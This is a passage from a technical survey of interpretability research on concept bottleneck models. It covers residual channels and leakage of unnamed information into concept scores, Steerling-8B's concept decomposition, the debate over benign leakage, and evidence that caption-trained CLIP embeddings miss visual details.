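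The same thing happened on MNIST-Addition. Models with a linear final layer were either very accurate but wholly dependent on the channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Debot and Marra gave the concept memory reasoner rules taken from a decision tree, which supplied the missing way to combine the digits. It then reached nearly perfect accuracy with almost no dependence on the channel.

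People like linear final layers because they can read off how much each concept counts. But a linear layer can't combine concepts, so the combinations end up in the channel, where people can't read them. In the animal results of Marcou and colleagues, the final classifier was linear, so some of the 23 points that the channel added may have come from combinations of the nine concepts still on the list.

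Two other checks don't settle the matter. Some researchers train the channel to be statistically independent of the concepts, so that it can't duplicate them. Debot and Marra object that the channel may still carry any amount of other information. Other researchers measure how much information the channel adds about the answer beyond what the concepts provide. But a linear model could give all its concepts zero weight and use only one unnamed number computed from the same facts. Its concepts would look complete by this measure, but a person reading the weights would learn nothing about how any concept affects the answer.

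### Steerling-8B

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). It writes by filling in masked words, one block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Its list of concepts is far longer than any in the image experiments. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags, and an automated process clustered these into 33,732 concepts covering topics, tone and other properties. In a blind test of a sample, people rated how well names fitted sets of characteristic words. The automated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

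Just before the output, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ is the contribution of the known concepts, û is that of 101,196 "unknown concepts" (three times as many as the known ones), and ε is the remainder. Each known concept i has a learned vector K_i and a score k_i between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of all the k_i·K_i. The model builds û in the same way, but nobody supplied labels for the unknown concepts, so they are features the model learned on its own. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* nevertheless presents some of them as understandable after the fact.

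The output score for any word y is h·W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that word. Because this is linear, the score also splits into three:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

The three parts k̂, û and ε always add up exactly to h, the state that the model would have used anyway, because ε equals h − k̂ − û by definition. Even if the concept scores were random, the remainder ε would make up the difference. Whether the known concepts contribute anything useful depends on training.

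Four losses shape that training:

- The *language loss* penalises wrong predictions of the masked words.
- The *concept loss* penalises known-concept scores that disagree with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the model works out the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k_t), where k_t is its score at token t.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains û to match whatever is left of h after subtracting the concepts that the labels say are present. The better it matches, the smaller the remainder.
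- The *independence loss* penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat the known ones.

The model also drops the remainder at random during training, which discourages it from relying on ε. For much of training, it sometimes uses the true concept labels instead of its own scores, to limit leakage.

### How much of the output comes from known concepts?

Madsen and colleagues summarise the split with a measure they call *concept contribution*:

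(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

After its main training and a shorter second stage, Steerling-8B had a concept contribution of 0.876. Guide Labs reports a similar figure of over 84% in its release post, *Steerling-8B*, and takes it as a sign that predictions flow through concepts, so that editing a concept changes what the model does.

The figure of 0.876 is easy to misread because it includes unknown concepts as well as known ones. It means that the remainder accounts for about an eighth of the total. It would be the same if known concepts supplied 80% and unknown ones 8%, or the reverse. None of the four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track gives the share of the known concepts alone, which is the share a person could read. In the terms used for image models, û and ε are both residual channels.

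Taking absolute values creates another problem. Suppose that for some word the known concepts contribute +4, the unknown ones −4 and the remainder +1. Concept contribution is then 8/9, or 0.89, but the two kinds of concept cancel out and the word's final score of +1 equals the remainder. Adapting SIS would be more informative, by replacing û and ε with their averages and counting how often the model still predicts the same word. The release post mentions a check that removes the remainder, but this leaves the unknown concepts in place.

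Madsen and colleagues tested a model that never has a remainder. The design, described in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, passes only k̂ + û to the output, so concept contribution is 1 by construction. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the same model with the remainder. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance, and the team kept the remainder.

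To save memory, Madsen and colleagues compress the vectors of the unknown concepts so that û can vary in at most 256 directions, while the internal state of the trial model has 2,304. The remainder has to carry much of what doesn't fit. In another trial, removing the compression raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90. The remainder may also hold some knowledge that even 135,000 concepts can't express. The damage from dropping it therefore reflects both the size of the unknown channel and the limits of the vocabulary.

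### When the two sets of concepts overlap

If the unknown concepts duplicate the known ones, a person who suppresses a known concept may leave a working copy in û. The independence loss is meant to prevent this. The loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds of Steerling-8B's main training, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues think it rose because the training text had become more heavily masked at the same time as the model was relying more on its own concept scores and less on the true labels. The problem had not appeared in their small trials.

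A revised loss brought the figure down from 1.907 at the end of the main training to 1.546 after the second stage. Training the model to follow instructions then raised it to 2.863, even though concept contribution improved to 0.893. So a model can pass more of its output through "concepts" while the named and unnamed ones become less distinct from each other.

A low independence loss wouldn't rule out duplication either, because the loss detects only linear relationships. Suppose striped backs and yellow crowns are independent and each occurs in half the birds. Then their XOR, which is true when a bird has one or the other but not both, is uncorrelated with each of them. An unknown concept could encode this XOR without penalty, even though the two named concepts determine it completely.

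Steering experiments show more directly how much control the names provide. Madsen and colleagues added a known concept's vector to the model's internal state and had another model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, both for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. After the main training, steering expressed concepts more strongly than asking for them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly they steered. They then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the scores to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for quality. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which draws on Steerling-8B's known concepts, reports that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors even when the internal representations were nearly perfect.

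### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues claim that models built this way become easier to understand as they grow. They trained models of many sizes with the concept module, fitted curves to four measures of interpretability, and used the curves to predict the values for Steerling-8B. All four measures improved with computing power in the smaller models. One of them, the concept loss, was close to zero throughout, partly because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. The table gives predictions for the other three, based either on computing power alone or on model size and amount of data together.

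| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Match between concept names and the words they favour (1–5) | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Madsen and colleagues note that the independence loss was lower than the first kind of curve predicted. But it was more than twice what the second kind predicted, and the second kind had fitted the smaller models better. The curves also extrapolate far beyond the smaller models with concepts, whose computing budgets span a factor of about 30. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of them, and it is the only evidence for the trend at that scale.

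Some of the improvement may also come from keeping the concept module the same size while the rest of the model grows. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B. A tiny network has to fit well over 100,000 concept vectors into a few hundred dimensions, so a larger one should separate them better.

Models with the module seem to remain capable. In matched pairs of smaller models, adding it only slightly changed the relation between computing power and performance. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about six points below the mean of six open models of similar size that used two to 16 times as much computing power.

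The evidence that interpretability grows with model size is weaker. In larger models, more of the output passes through the module as a whole, and the known concepts' vectors line up better with their names. But concept contribution would also rise if only the unknown concepts' share of the output grew while the remainder's shrank. A person reading the 33,732 names would then understand no more of the output than before.

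## How do named concepts come to carry unnamed information?

The score a model gives a named concept can also carry information about unnamed features, so the model can use those features without a separate channel. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. Half the remaining digits were odd, so a classifier given the true values could do no better than chance, 50%, but one given the model's soft scores was right 69% of the time.

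The result is more surprising because the concept detector had finished training before training on the odd-even task began. Nothing had rewarded it for separating odd digits from even ones.

### Why a soft score carries more than its concept

A concept detector typically ends by computing a weighted sum, a, of the features it has extracted from the image and converting it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The sum shows which side of the yes-or-no boundary the image is on and how far away it is. Suppose images of two digits have sums of −3 and −5, so their scores for "is a four" are 0.047 and 0.007. Both scores mean "almost certainly not a four", but the next part of the model receives the exact numbers, and it can learn that scores above 0.02 usually go with odd digits.

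A concept score can carry unnamed information whenever its distance from the boundary happens to correlate with the answer. In the digit data, an image's position along the direction of greatest variation is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that position, and the "is a five" score −0.67, so the two scores gave the classifier approximate information about it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiment with a different classifier and got 67.3% accuracy with soft scores. When they rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

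The concepts don't have to relate to digits. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and treated the side an image fell on as a concept. Soft scores gave 59% accuracy on a similar odd-even task with one such concept, 83% with ten and 92% with a hundred, compared with 99% for a network that saw all the pixels. Rounding the scores to yes or no helped less here than in the first experiment. A hundred rounded concepts still gave 78%, since enough yes-or-no answers can locate an image quite well in pixel space, whatever the questions mean.

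Leakage tends to be worse when the list of named concepts is incomplete and the detectors learn jointly with the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues made a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are true. They named only two of the concepts. Given the true values of those two, the best possible accuracy is 75%, because the third concept determines the answer whenever exactly one of them is true. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores predicted its own concept almost perfectly (at least 0.97 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing), but also predicted the missing concept at about 0.75. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept lowered that 0.75 only to about 0.69, so a residual channel doesn't necessarily prevent leakage into the named scores.

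### Two ways to define leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each score with the concept it is named after. Write C_i for the true value of a concept and Ĉ_i for the model's score. *Task leakage* means that the score tells more about the answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).

*Interconcept leakage* means that it tells more about some other concept than the true value does, so that I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).

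Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together. Their measure is the information that the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows every true value:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

This fits neatly with the signal outside the vocabulary, I(Y;X|C). The model computes its scores from the input, so they can't hold more information than the input does, and I(Y;Ĉ|C) can be at most I(Y;X|C). If there is no residual channel, I(Y;Ĉ|C) is the part of the unnamed signal that is hidden in the named scores, and the rest is suppressed. (Strictly, it is the part that the final layer could use, since the layer might ignore some of it.)

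The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a species consists of the birds that have a striped back or a yellow crown but not both. Knowing only whether a bird has a striped back doesn't help predict whether it belongs to the species, so if the "striped back" score also encodes crown colour, it has up to one bit of task leakage. But the true values of both concepts determine whether the bird belongs, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero. It is also zero for any model of the bird photographs that uses the full list of 112 attributes, because the attribute labels identify every species.

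The reverse can happen too. In the earlier example, wing colour sorts four species into pairs, and feather texture separates the species within each pair. If a "wing colour" score tracks only the texture, it carries one bit about the species, the same amount as the true wing colour. Comparing the two amounts therefore shows no task leakage, even though the score adds a full bit about the species once the true wing colour is known (I(Y;Ĉ|C) = 1 bit).

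To estimate the conditional measure, Makonnen and colleagues trained one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compared the probabilities the two classifiers assigned to the right answer. They tested this method on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally fell as the leakage did, but their size depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which the true quantity can't be.

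### What Parisini and colleagues measured

Parisini and colleagues score task leakage from 0 to 1. For each concept, they calculate (I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y))/H(Y) and replace any negative value with zero, then average over the concepts. They use a similar score for interconcept leakage.

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage can occur without showing up in accuracy at all. They compared two soft models of computer-drawn shapes that both got 100% of the concepts and 100% of the answers right. The models differed only in that one was trained with ten times more weight on the concept labels. The researchers then replaced every score with the concept's true value. Every score was already on the correct side of 0.5, so this only made changes such as moving 0.8 to 1. The model with more concept supervision stayed at 100% accuracy, but the other fell to about 33% because its final layer had been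 relying on differences such as the one between 0.8 and 1.

Across eight test settings, models with a higher task-leakage score lost more accuracy when all their concepts were corrected to the true values. The correlation ranged from 0.49 on a set of skin lesions to 0.84 on the computer-drawn shapes, and was 0.72 on the birds. So the score is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict precisely how a given model will respond to corrections.

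Parisini and colleagues also changed one part of the design at a time to see what causes leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Giving the concept labels more weight reduced it, but never to zero. When the answer depended non-linearly on the concepts, a linear final layer increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. A linear layer can't compute non-linear combinations of concepts, so those combinations may end up inside the named scores if there is no residual channel to hold them.

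### Random strings as concepts

The most extreme results come from models that use a vision-language model to score a list of words, as Oikarinen and colleagues' design and many later ones do. Tapli and colleagues gave such models two lists that have nothing to do with pictures: 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "qkfns", and words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". On ImageNet100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of thing, linear models exceeded 85% accuracy with either list. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings made almost no difference.

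A short derivation shows how this can happen. Let f(x) be the *embedding* of picture x, a list of d numbers that a ready-made image network computes. (Here f is the image network, not the final part of the bottleneck model.) A matrix W_c turns the embedding into K concept scores, with one row for each word. Another matrix, W_f, turns the scores into a score for each class. The prediction is therefore

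W_f W_c f(x).

An ordinary linear probe has no concepts and predicts W f(x) straight from the embedding. Suppose W_c has *full column rank*, which means that its d columns are linearly independent. This requires at least as many words as the embedding has numbers, K ≥ d. Then there is a matrix W_c⁺ = (W_cᵀW_c)⁻¹W_cᵀ that undoes W_c, so that W_c⁺W_c is the identity matrix. If we choose W_f = W W_c⁺, then

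W_f W_c f(x) = W W_c⁺ W_c f(x) = W f(x).

The bottleneck model now makes exactly the same predictions as the probe, whichever probe we started with. Describing the embedding with words has only changed its coordinates, and the final layer can change them back.

Suppose the embedding has 512 numbers. A list of 600 words can supply 512 independent directions, and if it does, the final layer can recover the whole embedding. A list of 50 words supplies at most 50 independent directions, so two pictures whose embeddings differ only in the other 462 dimensions get identical scores, and no final layer can tell them apart. The number of independent directions sets this limit, whatever the words mean. Fifty random strings can preserve as many dimensions as 50 sensible words, and 600 words that point in similar directions may preserve few.

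Meaning can still matter when the list is short, because it affects which 50 dimensions are preserved. Words chosen for the task are more likely to align with the differences between classes. For random directions, *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that the expected error in reproducing a linear probe falls linearly as the number of concepts grows, reaching zero at d concepts. With 50 random directions in a 512-dimensional space, about 90% of the error would remain. But this is the error in the probe's numerical output, and a classifier can often pick the right class from an approximate output.

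A linear classifier can work without full column rank. It needs at most 99 directions to separate 100 classes, so a shorter list could work perfectly if it happened to cover them. The random list in the experiment was long enough for full column rank anyway, because it had 2,500 strings and the image network, ResNet-50, produces 2,048 numbers.

The derivation also allows the final layer to use any weights. Oikarinen and colleagues permit only a few dozen nonzero weights per class, which should rule out most of the matrices that undo W_c. But *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this sparse design stays almost as accurate when the concept labels are shuffled among the training images. In the same test, the accuracy of a model with hard concepts falls to chance or close to it.

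### What a nonlinear encoder and a teacher change

Tapli and colleagues propose adding a nonlinear layer between the embedding and the concept scores, so the two matrices no longer multiply into one. With this layer, replacing the sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. The names now affected accuracy, though part of the drop could be due to the length of the lists, since the sensible one had 4,751 entries.

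But accuracy with random strings was still around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so meaningless concepts can carry a great deal of information even with the nonlinear layer. This layer sets negative numbers to zero, and a wide enough layer of this kind can in principle reproduce any linear map by handling the positive and negative parts separately, though whether it does so depends on training.

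The nonlinear layer also widens the accuracy gap. To narrow it, Tapli and colleagues use *distillation*, which trains the final layer to match both the correct labels and the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher, a linear probe on the embedding, scores 91.3% by itself.

| ImageNet100 accuracy | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear encoder | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Nonlinear encoder | 82.27% | 85.56% |

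The teacher reduces the nonlinear model's gap from 9.0 points to 5.7. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the gap falls less, from 13.7 points to 11.9.

In the procedure Tapli and colleagues describe, the teacher probably passes nothing into the concept scores, because the encoder learns to imitate the vision-language model's scores and the teacher then trains only the final layer on top of them. But the teacher bases its outputs on the whole embedding, including features that no word on the list names. A final layer that learns to match those outputs may get better at combining the concepts or at reading unnamed features from small differences in the scores, and either would raise accuracy. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models need further checks for leakage. One useful check would be to measure how much the teacher helps when the concepts are random strings, because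 any gain there couldn't come from the meaning of the words.

Another of their results suggests that the remaining gap is weak evidence about the vocabulary. They kept the image network and the word list the same and changed only the vision-language model that supplied the target scores. Accuracy ranged from 85.6% to 90.1%, so the gap ranged from 5.7 points down to 1.2.

They also offer a way to spot a bad list before training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts, convert the scores to a probability distribution and compute its entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. With the vision-language model SAIL, the sensible ImageNet100 list had an entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.50 for Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings. The measure is much less reliable with other models. When CLIP scored the bird photographs, the Roman law terms had slightly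 lower entropy than the real bird attributes (4.42 against 4.46).

### What the other remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts. Rounding the scores removes the small differences that the odd-even classifier relied on, and a final layer trained on true concept values cannot learn a code in the scores. But hard concepts also discard any signal outside the vocabulary and the model's uncertainty about the concepts.

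That uncertainty can be valuable. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists of examples whose concept is impossible to determine. Hard concepts gave 51.9% accuracy, no better than guessing, while soft ones gave 99.7%. As a compromise, they ran the concept detector many times with random parts switched off, rounded each output to yes or no, and averaged the results. This gave 95.2% accuracy on the ambiguous data and 50.2% on the odd-even task, where it should fail.

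It doesn't eliminate leakage as defined above, although it looks like an excellent compromise. In the ambiguous data, the concept's true value doesn't help predict the answer, but the averaged votes help a lot, which is task leakage by the formal definition. An accurate report that a concept is unclear therefore counts as leakage, just as a hidden code does, even though a radiologist might be glad to know that the model was uncertain whether an x-ray shows a bone spur.

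Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the scores continuous but penalise extra information in them. They point out that ordinary training requires a score to reveal its concept but doesn't stop it from revealing anything else. With Z_j as the score for concept C_j, their penalty is on

I(Z_j;X|C_j),

which is what the score tells about the image beyond the concept. In practice, each yes-or-no concept gets two target values, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and training penalises the squared distance between the score and its target. This pulls all striped birds towards the same score, whatever their feather texture. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that are left.

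To test the penalty, they left some known attributes off each list. Then, taking the listed concepts as known, they measured what fraction of the remaining uncertainty about the omitted attributes the scores removed. MPI3D, in the table below, is a set of pictures of simple objects on a robot arm.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, no penalty | Uncertainty removed, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, no penalty | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
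|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the penalty removed all the leakage but also lowered accuracy by about three quarters. Models that used hard concepts scored about the same, 24.2%, so the missing 75 points or so had come from information that the concepts didn't name. The penalty was less effective on CIFAR-10, a set of small, ordinary photographs in ten classes, where it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and left about 95% of the measured leakage in place.

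Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy isn't a flaw, because it shows that the predictions depend less on unnamed information. The penalty also made corrections more reliable. In ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, because each correction overwrote information the final layer was using.

They also found leakage of information that was irrelevant to the task. In a set of computer-drawn rooms, the scores of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 21% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation. So leakage may occur even when it doesn't help the model, which fits the odd-even experiment.

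Other researchers try to contain leakage without removing it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a decision tree on the true concept values. Where those values can't separate the remaining examples any further, the tree can split them by a soft score, such as whether "thick stroke" is above 0.9. The information gained from that split estimates the leakage at that point. People can then see which predictions depend on leaked information, but not what a score above 0.9 means. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) divides the classification into a hierarchy of m smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Keeping the classes separable then takes on the order of m·d random concepts instead of d. A list of meaningless words is therefore less likely to work, though a long enough list still could.

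Most of these methods require true concept labels, which models that get their concepts from a language model usually lack. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that this makes leakage much harder to reduce. The gap is awkward because these models can reach 85% with random strings.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. He uses "leakage" broadly, to include information in unnamed units beside the concepts as well as inside the named scores. If real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, a model without leakage loses whatever accuracy depends on the missing concepts. He thinks few people would accept that loss, and proposes aiming for *benign leakage* instead.

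Leakage is benign, in his definition, if the model's internal representation of the concepts can be split into a part that a correction changes and a remainder R that it leaves alone, with two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: the remainder holds nearly all the signal outside the vocabulary, so I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).
- *Localization*: what the model knows about a concept, as far as it matters for the answer, is in the part that a correction changes.

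To encourage this, he adds a training term like that of Marcou and colleagues, which penalises wrong answers after every concept has been corrected. If corrections do leave R alone, and the final layer is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

Training can't change H(Y|C), so the only way to lower this loss further is to increase I(Y;R|C), the useful information in the remainder. Minimizing the loss therefore directly promotes sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to follow because using the corrected values is simpler for a network than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere, but he doesn't prove this.

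His main example is a model that classifies the bird photographs using 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model with very little leakage, and the two models detected the concepts about equally well. Accuracy also rose when he corrected its concepts. He then compared the five largest weights in each model's final layer for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

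This is weaker evidence for leakage inside named scores than it looks, because the 500 units in this model are a residual channel that holds most of the unnamed signal. When each concept has only a single number, the model has no separate place to store unnamed information, so correcting the concept overwrites that information too. For example, in Espinosa Zarlenga's results on animals, with nine concepts and the extra training term, jointly trained single-number models were more accurate than the low-leakage model until he began correcting concepts, and then their accuracy dropped.

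The comparison of weights also leaves out most of the final layer. Five weights on named concepts are large, but 500 smaller ones can still have a large combined effect. The unnamed units presumably account for much of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

Parisini and colleagues would also question using corrections as evidence. In concept embedding models, a correction selects one of two vectors that the network computed from the image. They found that on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset, the vector matching the concept's true value carried more information about the answer than the other vector. Correcting a concept could then improve the answer partly because it selects a vector with more leaked information. The effect did not appear on three other datasets, so it can't explain every case where leaky models respond well to corrections.

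The deeper disagreement is about what a concept model should explain. Parisini and colleagues consider a model interpretable if people can trace its output to the levels of its named concepts. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the concept scores also encode signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the tumour grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. They conclude that if the missing concepts can't be added, the task isn't suited to a concept model.

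Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, so one may as well use the leaky model, which is more accurate. This seems to treat two kinds of explanation as one. A model that uses only hard concepts may be wrong about the patient because it lacks a concept, but its concepts account for everything its final layer used. With a leaky model, the doctor gets a better recommendation on average but can't see everything it was based on. He accepts that leakage could let a model rely on misleading correlations, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and leaves it aside. It may be the most important objection for someone who reads the concepts to catch such errors.

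The two sides agree more about how to build the models than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding an unnamed variable for the useful information that their penalty removes from the named scores. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage would allow the same design. The two sides would still disagree about how much a reader of the named scores then understands.

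## Do models trained on captions miss what captions leave out?

Several of the concept models described so far get their scores from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Captions are short. "A sparrow on a branch" leaves out which way the bird faces, how the light falls and what its back feathers look like. If CLIP's image embedding also lacks those details, no list of concepts scored from it can recover them, however long the list is.

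### How caption matching works

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original model on 400 million image-text pairs. At each step, the model receives a batch of pairs and has to pick out each image's own caption from all the captions in the batch. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, write the loss for one image as

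ℓ = −log( exp(sim(z, z₊)/τ) / Σₙ exp(sim(z, zₙ)/τ) ),

where z is the image's embedding, z₊ is its own caption's embedding, and the sum runs over that caption and the others in the batch. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The smaller τ is, the more a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose a photo of a sparrow has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the only other one, "a dog on a beach". With τ = 0.05, the model gives the right caption a probability of 88%.

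Encoding which way the sparrow faces can lower this loss only if it helps predict the caption. If people caption left-facing and right-facing sparrows the same way, the model can give the two photos identical embeddings without raising the loss. But encoding a detail can lower the loss even if no caption mentions it. For example, if a batch contains the captions "a song sparrow" and "a fox sparrow", and feather texture separates the two species, encoding the texture helps the model pick the right caption. The model is therefore most likely to miss features that don't help predict anything people write.

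People mention many other details only occasionally. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, argue that the image encoder does best to give such details little weight, because it has no information about whether a particular caption will mention them. To see why, let one direction in the embedding space stand for "sparrow" and another, at right angles to it, for "facing left". A caption that mentions only the sparrow points along the first direction, and one that mentions both points halfway between the two. Since every embedding has length one, an image that points more towards "facing left" points less towards "sparrow". If one caption in ten mentions the direction, the image's average similarity with its captions is highest when its "facing left" component is about 0.07. If half of them do, the best value is 0.38. (This simplified calculation ignores the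 other captions in the batch.)

A component of 0.07 barely affects the image's similarity with any caption. But it is still in the embedding, and a linear probe could find it by giving it a large weight.

### Changing what the captions say

Schrodi and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling the captions. They first measured whether two images' embeddings are more alike when the images share an object or when they share an attribute, such as a colour. Most of the 98 caption-trained models they examined were biased towards objects. Attribute words are more frequent than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web dataset, so the bias doesn't seem to come from objects being mentioned more often.

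They then trained five small models on pictures of digits that varied in properties such as colour and thickness. Each model's captions always mentioned one chosen property and mentioned the others only by chance, and the model became biased towards that property. The bias therefore depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the image shows it. In a further test, they added attributes to the captions without changing the pictures, which reduced the bias towards objects and raised accuracy. Similarly, models trained on 12 million web images got worse at finding the right caption when the researchers cut half of each training caption.

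But models with a bias towards objects can still recognise attributes. Across the 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between this bias and accuracy at recognising attributes. Models that were better at objects tended to be better at attributes too.

Santurkar and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR, which learns from images alone by matching two altered copies of the same picture. They trained both on the same set of about 120,000 photos from COCO, which has five careful descriptions of each photo, then trained linear probes for 12 other image classification tasks. SimCLR averaged 56.0% accuracy, and CLIP averaged 57.5% with one caption per photo and 61.3% when it drew from all five. But with 100,000 web images and their original captions, which often don't describe what is visible, CLIP did worse than SimCLR. When the researchers replaced those captions with machine-written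 descriptions, CLIP did as well as it had on COCO. They estimate that one captioned COCO photo helps CLIP as much as two to five captioned web images.

They also wrote artificial captions from the lists of objects in each COCO photo. CLIP averaged 59.2% when the captions named every object and 57.7% when they left some out. When training drew from several incomplete captions of each photo, it reached 59.3%. So leaving a detail out of one caption may do little harm if other captions of the same picture mention it. However, these tests all use object names or other labelled categories, so they can't reveal the loss of a detail that no caption helps the model learn.

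### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for missing detail. The researchers searched two image collections for pairs that CLIP's embeddings treat as nearly the same, with a similarity above 0.95, but that DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, separates clearly, with a similarity below 0.6. They built a test from 150 of these "CLIP-blind pairs", with one simple question about each image, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models that combine an image encoder with a language model scored only if they answered both questions in a pair correctly, so guessing would give 25%. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

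The researchers sorted the difficulties into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. They then gave ten caption-trained encoders a version of the test that required matching images to descriptions, with 15 pairs of images for each kind. The original CLIP matched both images correctly in 19.3% of pairs, and the best encoder did so in 39.3%. Larger models and more data clearly helped with only two kinds: colour and appearance, and state and condition. A single pair changes an encoder's score for one kind by almost seven percentage points, so small differences between encoders on any one kind mean little.

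These scores don't measure how often CLIP misses something in ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose pairs that it confuses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, compared a CLIP model with a DINO model trained on the same images, and looked for pairs that either model confused but the other separated. DINO, an image-only method like DINOv2, gave similar embeddings to pictures with matching colours or styles that CLIP separated by their content.

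Multimodal models have improved greatly since 2024. GPT-5 ranks first on the CLIP-blind pairs in Wizwand's *vision understanding* leaderboard, with 86.33%. That equals 259 of the 300 questions but no whole number of the 150 pairs, so the score probably counts questions. If so, GPT-5 is about nine points behind people, and got both questions right in between 73% and 86% of pairs. Newer models still have visual weaknesses. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 84–85% on two broad groups of tasks but 56% on a third. These results are for whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the image encoders.

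### Missing, or out of reach?

A model may fail to match an image with the right description either because the image embedding lacks the necessary information or because the text doesn't pick that information out. We can tell which by trying a text prompt and a linear probe on the same embedding.

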